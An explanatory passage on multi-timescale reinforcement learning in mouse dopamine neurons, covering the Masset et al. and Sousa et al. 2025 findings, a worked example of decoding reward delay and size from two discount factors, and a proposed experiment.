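Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded 50 dopamine neurons in mice that had learned that four odours predicted water after different delays, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. The neurons responded less to odours that meant a longer wait. Some responses fell much faster than others, which should not happen if the brain learns with a single discount factor. For individual neurons, though, a single discount factor described the decline better than a hyperbola did. Neurons with a short horizon in this task also tended to have one in a second task, which suggests that the horizon is a stable property of the cell.

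This is close to what Kurth-Nelson and Redish had assumed in 2009. Masset and colleagues propose that values at several discount factors can together encode when a reward will come and how large it is. Their proposal doesn't require each neuron to be a small controller with an interest of its own, although Masset, in an article from Harvard, describes some of the neurons as ones that "primarily care about immediate outcomes".

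For a single reward, the values at two discount factors are enough to work out its delay and size. Suppose a cue has a value of 0.25 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 1.458 at 0.9. The second value is 5.832 times the first. Each step of delay multiplies that ratio by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and 1.8³ = 5.832, so the reward is three steps away. Its size is therefore 0.25 / 0.5³ = 2. Either value alone would be ambiguous, since 0.25 could also mean a reward of 0.5 one step away.

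With this information, another part of the brain can apply any discount factor, or discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues decoded the expected time of the water from the mice's neurons in much this way, and did so better than when they assumed a single discount factor. In their simulations, a separate network takes the values as input and selects actions.

The code also helps with estimation errors. When a cue has a low value, a learner with one discount factor can't tell whether the reward is far off or learning is incomplete. With two discount factors and equal learning rates, incomplete learning lowers both values by about the same proportion, so their ratio still gives the delay. In another simulation, the agent had to judge a cue after a single trial in which small random rewards surrounded a large one. The short-horizon values were more accurate when the large reward came early,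 because they left out most of the later noise. When it came late, only the long-horizon values reflected it. Here too, a short horizon can improve an estimate even if the agent has no preference for early rewards.

Whether the neurons' horizons are interests therefore depends on how the rest of the brain uses their values. If it averages the values and acts on the result, as in the model of Kurth-Nelson and Redish, the short-horizon neurons pull the animal towards early rewards, and they would lose influence if someone removed those rewards. If it uses the values to work out when rewards will arrive and how large they will be, a value computed at 0.5 is one of several measurements and does not favour any action. The recordings fit both accounts. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) prefer to describe a map, which suits the second account, in *A multidimensional distributional map of future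 reward in dopamine neurons*, published in the same issue of *Nature*.

An experimenter might distinguish between these two possibilities by artificially raising the values learned from the short-horizon neurons' signals. If those values act as votes on what to choose, the mouse should choose early rewards more often but still expect each reward at the right moment. If they are part of a code for time, the mouse should also misjudge the delay and start licking for the water too soon.
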